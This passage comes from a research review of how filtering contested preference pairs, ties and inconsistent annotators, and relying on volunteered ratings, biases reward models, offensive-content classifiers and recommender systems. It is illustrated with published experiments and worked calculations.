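| Neural network | The quality features are noisy, but a shortcut feature tracks true quality almost perfectly |
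| Language model choosing hotels | Irrelevant details track overall quality almost perfectly, while the real causes of quality have to be combined |
| Small reward-model example | The spurious feature changes only when one of the quality features changes by the same amount |

The noisy quality features in the neural-network experiment are probably the most relevant to real reward models, which can't measure accuracy perfectly. If length contains information about quality that the model can't get elsewhere, using length improves predictions on the training data. This problem can exist whether or not the developer drops close pairs, as the previous section showed.

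In the small reward-model example, we can't tell from the data which of the two features matters. The true weight on the quality feature is 0.1, but a weight of 0.05 on each feature would fit the data equally well. This is similar to the earlier example of unanimous pairs.

Two of the linear experiments are harder to explain, because their labels depended only on the quality features. In one, the spurious weights overshot the predicted level and then drifted down, but were still above it when training stopped after 15,000 steps, which is compatible with a slow approach to zero. In the other, accuracy stayed just below chance when the correlation was reversed, no matter how much data the model had.

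That second experiment also capped the total size of the weights. A cap can shift weight onto spurious features, because moderate weights on two correlated features can replace a large weight on one. But if the spurious features were noisy copies of the quality features, a cap alone would leave accuracy above chance. The published settings don't fully explain the result.

### Training on added ties

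Moya and colleagues propose adding ties in which both responses have the same quality but different spurious features, and choosing the recorded winner of each tie by coin flip.

This works because a label changes the model's weights more when the model gave it a low probability. Suppose a model gives the longer response in a tie an 88% chance of winning. If the coin picks that response, the update towards length is proportional to 0.12, but if it picks the shorter one, the update away from length is proportional to 0.88. These updates balance only when the model gives each response a 50% chance, at which point length no longer affects the score. They don't directly change the quality weights, because the responses don't differ in quality.

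The effect depends on how many ties the developer adds and how much their spurious features differ. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, and let λ and σ² be the average squared differences in each spurious feature among ordinary pairs and ties. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

If 30% of the pairs are ties and their spurious differences have five times the usual variance, this is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 5), or about 32%. The proof assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the signal behind the spurious weight.

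In the neural-network experiment, accuracy with the correlations reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs without ties. It rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. This gain is unlikely to come from having more data, since adding pairs without ties had not helped.

For the language-model experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data. The researchers then tested the model with those correlations unchanged, removed or reversed.

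Some training sets also contained 30% ties. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the most attractive values for all seven details and the other had the least attractive. In "uninformative" ties, the details still followed the small remaining difference in quality. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Training data | Correlations unchanged | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
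| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie helped. In a separate test, accuracy with reversed correlations rose by 11 percentage points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22 points when they made up half.

However, the informative ties may not have made the model ignore the seven details. A model that ignored them would have about the same accuracy in all three tests. This model was more accurate when the correlations were reversed than when they were removed, which is hard to explain if it simply relied on the details less.

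### Choosing which ties to add

In October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, examined which ties are worth adding. They first train a model on ordinary pairs, then use it to score the responses in each candidate tie. If the model scores them equally, the tie gives it nothing to correct. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with score gap m is proportional to:

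m × tanh(m/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. A tie with a gap of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. The developer can select ties using only the model's scores, without having to identify the spurious features.

The researchers compared this rule with random selection on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safe response was always the correct choice, and it usually contained more blue diamonds in training but fewer in the test. With 500 added ties, accuracy under reversed correlations was:

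| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, adding 300 selected ties worked better than adding 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of ties added approached the size of the whole pool, because both methods were then adding nearly the same ties.

Lin and colleagues also prefer pairs with large score gaps, but because they treat a large gap as a sign that one response is clearly better. If a developer already knows that the responses are equally good, however, a large gap shows that the model is rewarding something irrelevant.

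As in the neural-network experiment, the models' inputs in the follow-up gave incomplete information about quality. In the synthetic data, the labels depended on a hidden quality that the other features only partly revealed. In the new hotel task, quality included a random component missing from the model's inputs, but the seven irrelevant details usually tracked total quality, including that component. This made the details useful evidence during training, which prevents the cancellation.

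Ignoring such evidence lowers accuracy on the original distribution. In a linear version of the experiment, adding all 500 ties reduced that accuracy from 86.0% to about 84.2%, but raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1% when the spurious features carried no information. The second test helps distinguish a model that ignores the spurious features from one that has learned to use them backwards, which would do well when the correlations were reversed but not when they disappeared.

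### Natural ties are different from constructed ones

The experiments show that adding suitable ties can reduce reliance on spurious features. The researchers built these ties themselves and never removed any from human data, so the experiments do not show that discarding natural ties increases that reliance.

Natural ties may teach a reward model how annotators trade style against quality. Suppose annotators value a point of style at half a point of quality. They will call two responses equal if one leads by one point in quality and the other leads by two points in style. A reward model trained to score these responses equally learns this trade-off, so it will still reward style. By contrast, a constructed tie between two equally accurate responses with different styles teaches it to give style no weight.

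If annotators care only about quality, their ties are more like the constructed ones. A short response and a long one may tie because they are equally good, and training on that pair discourages a preference for length. Dropping the pair doesn't necessarily create such a preference, though, because the model can still learn the right weights from the remaining pairs if it has good measures of quality.

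Developers who want to keep natural ties can also use a formula with three outcomes instead of flipping a coin. In an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that Roger Davidson published in 1970, a parameter ν controls how common ties are. Let s be A's score minus B's, and let T = e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2) + ν. The probabilities are:

P(A wins) = e^(s/2)/T

P(tie) = ν/T

P(B wins) = e^(−s/2)/T

If ν = 1 and the scores are equal, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one third. If A leads by two points, A wins 67% of the time, B wins 9% and the rest are ties. Among the pairs with a winner, A wins 88%, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

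This holds for any lead, because ν cancels when we divide the chance that A wins by the chance that B wins. If annotators follow Davidson's formula, a developer who drops ties loses some precision but does not bias the reward model. In an older model by Rao and Kupper, annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Dropping those ties stretches the reward scale but does not change the relative weights of the features.

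Both formulas assume that annotators share one scale. They treat ties as data, but they can't distinguish a pair of equally good responses from a pair that annotators disagree on because their standards differ.

### Do annotators simply like length and flattery?

When a reward model favours long or flattering responses, a simpler explanation may be that annotators like them and the model has learned this correctly. If so, keeping every contested pair would not help, because the full data would contain the same preference.

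Moya and colleagues' account of spurious features partly overlaps with this explanation. They give the example of annotators who prefer longer responses of the same quality, but their formal analysis assumes that changing a spurious feature leaves human preferences unchanged. If annotators prefer longer responses, the trained model's weight on length may be undesirable but is not a statistical error.

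*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. It examines five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, their correlation was −0.12 with human preference labels and +0.36 with the preferences of a strong reward model. If the reward model had merely learned the preferences of annotators like these, the two correlations should have had the same sign.

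The evidence is not conclusive. An average over five features can hide a preference for one of them. For example, people may like long responses but dislike vague ones. Response quality could also affect the human correlation. If responses with more jargon tend to be less accurate, annotators may reject them for their errors while still preferring jargon when accuracy is equal. The annotators who supplied the reward model's training data may also have had different preferences from the people in the comparison.

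Even if the reward model exaggerates human preferences, the correlations do not show why. Filtering, noisy measures of quality, and a tendency to learn easy features first could each produce the same gap between people and reward models.

### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers could start with one pool of natural preference pairs and train three sets of reward models. One set would use the whole pool, another would leave out the contested pairs, and the third would leave out the same number of pairs at random. The random removal controls for dataset size, since training on less data can itself make a reward model worse. In the full pool, the researchers could use each annotator's vote as a separate label, so they would not have to assign an artificial winner when the vote is split.

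The main test set should include contested pairs at their natural rate. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because labels on true ties are random and even a correct reward model may predict them poorly. The researchers should also test pairs in which careful reviewers have established that the shorter or plainer response is better. Because filtering can stretch the reward scale, they should compare the effect of extra length at equal quality with the effect of quality.

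If reward models choose correctly about 75% of the time, detecting a difference of two percentage points with 80% power takes roughly 7,000 test pairs for each model. Testing the models on the same pairs could reduce this number. Each condition would also need several training runs, since reward models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

HelpSteer3 would be a reasonable starting point because the pairs that Nvidia left out of training are public. However, its instruction to break ties in favour of the shorter response could make the filter look less likely to encourage length.

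If the models trained without contested pairs relied more on length than those trained after pairs were removed at random, filtering would be the cause. If both groups of models relied on length equally, but still more than careful reviewers do, the more likely causes would be annotators' tastes or the models' limited ability to judge quality. Adding constructed ties to each dataset would then show whether the ties correct a problem that filtering caused or one that was already there.

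## What annotator disagreement contains, and what removing annotators changes

Whether a developer can safely drop contested items depends on how much of the disagreement is noise and how much comes from annotators applying different standards. Studies of individual votes give some evidence of how much each contributes. Some developers remove annotators instead of items, which can change the labels on all the remaining items.

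### Why annotators prefer different responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) examines the individual votes behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, including the pairs that Nvidia dropped before training. The paper counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

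They then read samples of contested pairs and recorded the apparent causes, often more than one per pair:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
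| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the responses and the annotators didn't state them. Two responses often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one. Counting length differences in uncontested pairs as well would help show how much of the disagreement length causes.

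Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Small slips on close calls can't easily explain such strong disagreement. But agreement was low in general, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. With that much noise, even annotators who shared a single scale would sometimes strongly prefer opposite responses.

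### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models and measured the gap between the scores of the two responses in each test pair. For a model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The gap on contested pairs was therefore about halfway between the other two, although the researchers describe it as akin to the gap on agreed pairs. On the most strongly contested pairs, though, the gap was 1.34, so the model scored one response well above the other where annotators were most divided.

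A small score gap therefore did not help find disagreement. When the researchers used it to pick out strongly contested pairs, ordinary reward models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Models that predicted the spread of ratings as well as the average did better, with AUROCs of up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. So a developer who uses the score-gap filters in the previous section to drop pairs with small gaps is not necessarily dropping the pairs people disagree about.

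Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses, because such judges pick a winner about as often when people disagree as when they agree. But removing them would also change what a benchmark tests. The researchers read the 50 prompts that their model ranked as most divisive in one benchmark, WildBench, and in 21 of them the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse. Without those prompts, WildBench would test less of a model's judgment about when to refuse.

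### Offensive tweets at three levels of agreement

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, tested directly how contested items affect a classifier. They collected 10,753 tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter, and five annotators marked each tweet as offensive or not. From these, the researchers built training sets of 900 tweets at each level of agreement, half of them offensive by majority vote, and trained BERT on each set and on combinations of them. The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

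| Training tweets | Number | All test tweets | Unanimous | Split 4–1 | Split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 74.6 | 84.7 | 76.3 | 55.2 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 73.4 | – | – | – |
| 3–2 | 900 | 63.9 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 57.4 |
| Unanimous and 3–2 | 1,800 | 72.3 | – | – | – |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 72.8 | – | – | – |
| All three | 2,700 | 74.5 | – | – | – |

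These results favour a mild filter that removes the 3–2 tweets but keeps the 4–1 tweets. Adding the 3–2 tweets to the unanimous ones doubled the training data but lowered the score by 2.3 points. Adding the 4–1 tweets instead raised the score slightly. Even on 3–2 test tweets, the best classifier in the table had not trained on any 3–2 tweets.

The 3–2 labels still contained information. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced them with coin flips, the score of a classifier trained only on the 3–2 tweets fell from 63.9 to 50.5. Carelessness seems to explain little of the disagreement, because the researchers had already removed annotators who did badly on tweets with clear answers. Many of the 3–2 tweets needed more context, expressed anger at nobody in particular or asked rhetorical questions.

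The low scores on 3–2 test tweets partly reflect unstable labels. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a tweet offensive, the majority of a five-person panel would call it offensive only 68% of the time. A classifier could judge the tweet as most people do and still be scored wrong because of who happened to be on the panel.

Requiring unanimity would also change the mix of labels. In the full dataset, annotators were unanimous on 50% of the tweets the majority found inoffensive but only 26% of those the majority found offensive. Keeping only unanimous tweets would therefore cut the offensive share from 31% to 19%. Leonardelli and colleagues trained on equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets, so their scores do not reflect this effect.

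If annotators vote independently, requiring all five to agree multiplies the log-odds of an "offensive" label by five, an effect like that of requiring unanimous preference pairs. A tweet that 40% of people find offensive has a 32% chance of an "offensive" label under majority voting, but only a 12% chance if it enters the data through a unanimous vote. A perfectly flexible classifier trained on the unanimous labels would still rank tweets in the right order, but it would be very overconfident on the divisive ones.

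### Tests with newer models

A later study also found lower scores on contested tweets. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, trained six text classifiers on the same dataset. All six had F1 scores of 90 to 93 on unanimous tweets and about 60 on tweets where the annotators split 3–2. Their strongest model classified one tweet as inoffensive with 97% confidence, although three of the five annotators had found it offensive.

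*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found the same with 12 language models that had no extra training. GPT-4o, for example, scored 85.2 on unanimous tweets, 74.6 on 4–1 tweets and 57.1 on 3–2 tweets. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's would presumably do better on the clear cases but may not do much better on 3–2 tweets, because greater ability doesn't help a model guess which way a closely divided panel went.

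The results on training conflict, however. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on tweets from three levels of annotator agreement (unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2), with 1,800 tweets from each level. Accuracy was 75.8% with unanimous tweets alone and 84.2% with all three levels, but the second training set was three times as large. When both training sets had 3,600 tweets, accuracy was 80.3% with unanimous and 4–1 tweets and 82.5% with 4–1 and 3–2 tweets. Leaving out the unanimous tweets gave the better result even when the test tweets were unanimous.

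The proportion of offensive tweets may explain part of this. In the dataset's training split, 17% of unanimous tweets are offensive, compared with 45% of 3–2 tweets, so a model trained mostly on unanimous tweets may have learned to label too few tweets offensive. This can't fully explain the result, because training on unanimous and 3–2 tweets worked slightly worse (79.3%) than training on unanimous and 4–1 tweets. The safest reading is that 3–2 tweets make poor training data on their own, and that their value in a mixture depends on the model and on the rest of the mixture.

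*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit from keeping disagreement. The researchers collected 1,095 people's ratings of 1,761 AI responses and used them to fine-tune seven language models. Training on every rating of toxicity reduced toxic output by about 53% more than training on majority votes. But the full set had 5,475 ratings and the majority-vote set had at most 1,761, so the amount of data could again explain some of the difference.

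Researchers who keep contested items can train on the majority label, the share of votes or each annotator's own vote. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, no earlier work appears to have measured how these choices affect contested and unanimous items separately.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

All of these studies treat a vote as a sign of what the voter thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They used two datasets to look for the same behaviour in AI feedback.

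In PRISM, people score AI responses on a 100-point scale, and some scored the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. Because these cases were selected for large differences, the proportions don't show how common meaningless ratings are in PRISM as a whole.

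The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Most of the prompts (64%) were meant to be borderline, falling near the middle of the scale. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. One person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a similar request, in different words, at 0.

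### Removing the inconsistent half

To compare whole annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. They then calculated, for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from that annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with low ratios are considered consistent. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, with no clear division between good and bad annotators.

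Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Because the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that Ghafouri and colleagues report as the shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

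They also report that filtering flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts, which again seems to overstate the effect. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The reported figure seems to combine these two counts, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Filtering keeps only the consistent annotators, so it flips the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11%.

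Even 11% would be a lot for a safety dataset, but some of those flips may be due to chance. With so many borderline prompts, removing a random half of the annotators could also flip some verdicts, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. Ordinary traffic would contain more clear cases and so fewer flips.

### What the consistency measure picks up

The ratio may not measure consistency at all. Suppose a theme has five prompts, ranging from a harmless safety question to a request for dangerous instructions. One annotator judges each prompt on its merits and gives ratings of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another finds the whole subject alarming and gives 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95. If each annotator's ratings have a variance of 1,000 across all prompts, the ratio is 0.03 for the alarmed annotator and 1 for the careful one, whose ratings are therefore no better than random by this measure.

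The alarmed annotator also gives higher harm ratings on average, so this behaviour alone could produce a negative correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings. If it explains much of the observed correlation, dropping "inconsistent" annotators would make the remaining labels depend more on a prompt's subject and less on what it asks for. A safety classifier trained on those labels would raise more false alarms on harmless questions about dangerous topics.

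The ends of the scale could also contribute. Suppose a mild theme has prompts with harm levels of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a serious theme has prompts at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict annotator adds 30 points to each and a lenient one subtracts 30, but ratings can't go above 100 or below 0. On the serious theme, the strict annotator's ratings bunch up at 100, which gives a ratio of 0.17, compared with 0.53 for the lenient annotator. Yet both rank the prompts in the same order, and neither answers at random. The ratios are reversed on the mild theme, so this effect would create an overall correlation in the observed direction only if serious themes were more common.

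A third possibility is that Ghafouri and colleagues are right, and high ratios mostly come from people who aren't expressing real judgments. Random ratings average 50, so if careful annotators average well above that, people who rate at random will look lenient, and removing them will bring the mean closer to what people actually think.

The published correlation can't distinguish these explanations. Asking the same people to rate some of the same prompts again would help. The annotator who gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 should give roughly the same ratings a week later, while someone answering at random should not. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeated items for future datasets. They say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by these measures would improve a reward model.

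### A stricter panel

The shift in harm ratings can occur without collider bias, because removing annotators who tend to give low ratings raises the average. The prompts stay the same, but a stricter panel now labels them. A classifier trained on the new labels could learn that panel's standard perfectly, and more data from the same people would not bring it closer to everyone else's. Whether the change is an error depends on whose judgment the developer wanted.

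Collider bias can still arise among the annotators who remain. Suppose carelessness and leniency both raise a person's inconsistency ratio but are unrelated among all annotators. Exclusion is then a collider (carelessness → excluded ← leniency). A lenient person has to be especially careful to stay in, so the lenient annotators who remain may be more careful than the strict ones. A researcher who studied only the remaining annotators might conclude that careful people are naturally more lenient. This false correlation between traits would be separate from the higher average rating.

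Excluding annotators could also remove particular social groups, but there is little sign of that here. Li, Mire and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, although annotators' traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency, though with about 100 annotators they could have missed small effects.

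### What careless answers cost

Developers need not keep every answer. Li, Mire and colleagues excluded eight of the 108 PluriHarms participants for failing attention checks, such as an instruction to give a rating between 40 and 60. In PRISM, one participant gave a score of 91 to a response that merely repeated the user's message.

Leonardelli and colleagues' coin-flip test shows how much such answers can harm a classifier. Their classifier scored 74.6 when trained on 900 tweets with unanimous labels. Adding 900 tweets with random labels lowered the score to 68.4. Half of a training set is an extreme share, but one would expect random labels to lower the score.

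In preference data, purely random votes mainly weaken the signal. If 90% of careful annotators prefer response A and a fifth of all votes are random, A's share falls to 82%. Random votes dilute preferences for accuracy and style alike, so they shouldn't by themselves make a reward model favour style.

Careless annotators may not answer at random. If a fifth of annotators always choose the longer response and the rest are evenly divided, the longer response wins 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. Removing those annotators would fix this bias, but a consistency check wouldn't find them, because someone who always picks the longer response gives the same answer every time.

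Excluding annotators is safer when it is based on questions whose answers don't depend on opinion, such as an instruction to choose a number between 40 and 60. The clear-cut tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues used to screen annotators come close, since three linguists had agreed on every one. Excluding people for disagreeing with the majority on borderline items is less safe, because it can remove careful annotators who apply a different standard along with careless ones.

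## Evidence from recommender systems on ratings that users choose to give

Unlike the annotators in the previous section, who rated whatever items the researchers gave them, chatbot users choose which responses to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The best evidence on the effects of that choice comes from recommender systems, which suggest songs, films or products, because some researchers have also asked users to rate randomly chosen items. Volunteered ratings can make people seem far more enthusiastic than they are, but it is less clear how often these ratings rank items in the wrong order.

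### Exposure and the decision to rate

A rating exists only if a user came across an item and then decided to rate it. Both steps can depend on what the user thinks of the item. People look for things they expect to like, recommenders show them more such items, and people are more likely to rate an item when they have a strong opinion of it. *Recommender Systems* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2011) reports that users have supplied only 1% to 5% of the possible ratings in typical datasets.

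Statisticians call ratings "missing at random" if the chance that a rating is missing depends only on the observed data. For example, if an app plays jazz to people whose past ratings favour jazz, other people's jazz ratings can be missing at random. Ratings are "missing not at random" if the chance also depends on what the missing rating would have been, as when listeners don't rate songs that bore them.

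Testing a model on volunteered ratings can hide selection bias. Marlin and colleagues imagine a site where people only submit five-star ratings. A model trained on them would predict five stars for everything and make no errors on a test set from the same site, even if users would have given every unrated item one star.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) simulated a milder case. It took a set of real film ratings, filled in the missing ones, and adjusted the full set to match a distribution from *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009). A one-star rating was 64 times less likely to enter the data than a four-star or five-star one. One artificial predictor wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star films, and another did so for some four-star films. The first had a true average error of 0.102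 stars and the second 0.026. Measured on the ratings that entered the data, their errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked much better.

### Chosen songs and random songs

The classic real comparison comes from LaunchCast, an internet radio service that Yahoo ran. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, describe how 5,400 of its users each rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with the ones the same people had already volunteered for songs in the set. They also used the random ratings of 400 participants to estimate how likely a user was to have volunteered a rating, given their opinion of the song:

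| Stars | Share of random songs | Chance of a volunteered rating | Share of volunteered ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 1.4% | 31% |
| 2 | 24% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.7% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | 6.3% | 17% |
| 5 | 3% | 22.5% | 25% |

The shares of random songs are approximate because they are back-calculated from Schnabel and colleagues' simulation. The last column is calculated from the two before it. On these figures, the average rating is about 1.8 stars for random songs and 2.9 for songs that users chose to rate.

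It seems unlikely that the survey itself made people harsher, since about 1,700 ratings appeared in both sets and agreed well. The songs were chosen at random, but participants had chosen to join by clicking a link, and each had already volunteered at least ten ratings. Users who rarely rate anything may behave differently.

The study also asked participants how often they rate songs they hear, and 94% answered "very often" for songs they love, 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. If these answers are roughly accurate, the decision to rate can't explain why five-star songs were 16 times as likely as one-star songs to have a rating. Exposure probably explains most of that gap, because LaunchCast played people more of what they liked.

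LaunchCast's design may partly explain why listeners had little interest in rating neutral songs. Marlin and colleagues point out that listeners could influence what the service played only by rating songs, so they had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated but not songs they didn't mind. Patterns differ between sites. For example, when YouTube used star ratings, about 90% of them were the maximum.

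Selection on the rating can also change which item seems better. Suppose everyone would give one song three stars, while 30% of people would give another song five stars and the rest would give it one. The true averages are 3 and 2.2. With the chances in the table, 87% of the volunteered ratings for the second song would be five stars, and its average would be 4.5. If there are only two possible ratings, selection on the rating alone can't change the order of the items.

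### How much weighting helped

Schnabel and colleagues tried inverse-probability weighting on the Yahoo data and on a new dataset called Coat. For Coat, they paid 290 online workers to browse a simulated shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random. The models trained on ratings of self-selected items and predicted the ratings of random ones:

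| Dataset | Average error, unweighted | Average error, weighted | Mean squared error, unweighted | Mean squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1.154 | 0.810 | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coat | 0.920 | 0.860 | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Much of the gain in the Yahoo result may come from the fact that people dislike most random songs. With the distribution above, a model that predicted 1.8 stars for every song would have a mean squared error of about 1.1, far better than the unweighted model and only slightly worse than the weighted one. Schnabel and colleagues had calculated the Yahoo weights partly from 5% of the random ratings, which already show how low most random songs are rated.

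*Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2019) repeated the comparison with several kinds of weights. On the Yahoo data, the mean squared error fell from 1.91 to 1.06 when the weights used random ratings. When the weights didn't use random ratings, the error was between 1.71 and 1.98, so weighting barely helped and sometimes hurt. On Coat, where self-selected and random ratings differ less, even weights based on random ratings made almost no difference (1.109 without weighting and 1.105 with it).

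Those weights also did not improve the order of the recommendations. A standard measure of whether each user's favourite items were ranked highest stayed at 0.351 on the Yahoo data and fell slightly on Coat. Marlin and Zemel, however, found that modelling the missing ratings improved both predicted ratings and rankings of random songs. Neither result settles whether such corrections improve rankings. Each listener had rated only ten random songs and disliked most of them, so the test mainly measures whether a model can distinguish songs a listener dislikes from songs they dislike slightly less.

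Some of the improvement in predicted ratings goes beyond correcting the average. When Marlin and colleagues built the estimated chances that users would rate an item into their model, its average error fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. Always guessing one star would give an error of about 0.8. The gain was much smaller when the model had to learn these chances itself, even with good starting estimates.

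### Newer tests on old data

Later work mostly finds that some correction is better than none. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) compared more than a dozen existing methods with an uncorrected model on three datasets, and most of the methods did better. One dataset, KuaiRec, records how much of each video users watched, and covers more than 99% of the possible pairs of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found that testing a model on Coat's self-selected ratings still gave results far from the randomised benchmark.

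*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) uses weighting but calls choosing suitable weights a major challenge. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) reports better results from methods that combine weighting with a model of the missing ratings. That paper and *PUID* (2026) consider unrecorded factors, such as a friend's advice, that could affect both what people rate and how they rate it.

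There is less evidence that corrections help modern recommenders than the number of papers suggests, because so many of them use the same datasets. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) still tests its method on Coat, Yahoo and KuaiRec. Coat's ratings come from 290 paid shoppers and Yahoo's from a 2006 radio service, so results on them are a weak guide to how much a large commercial recommender would gain from corrections today.

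### When a model chooses its next training data

A recommender selects what people see, and their responses become training data for its next version. If the first version wrongly predicts that nobody will like a song, too few people hear it to produce the data that could correct the mistake.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this feedback loop with 100 users and a steady supply of new items. At each step, every user picked one item based on their own tastes and its place in a recommended list. The study compared several common kinds of recommender with one that listed items at random and an ideal one based on what each user would actually enjoy.

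When a recommender trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. When it retrained at every step, their choices became more alike than under the ideal recommender and stayed that way, but users did not enjoy the items correspondingly more. Users who enjoyed the items least tended to be those whose choices had converged most. Only the random recommender avoided this convergence.

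The simulation's results depend on its assumptions that users' tastes never change and that users already know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. Recommendations therefore had little chance to help by introducing people to things they would not have expected to enjoy.

Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, studied real users of a music discovery app. They found that a song's ratings reflected who had rated it more than how good it was, partly because some people rate much more generously than others. Personalised recommendations also inflated the ratings. Suppose 30% of all listeners would like each of two songs. If the app plays one to everybody and the other only to fans of its genre, 80% of whom like it, the second will look far better. Unlike a simple average, a model that includes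 each listener's tastes can correct for this.

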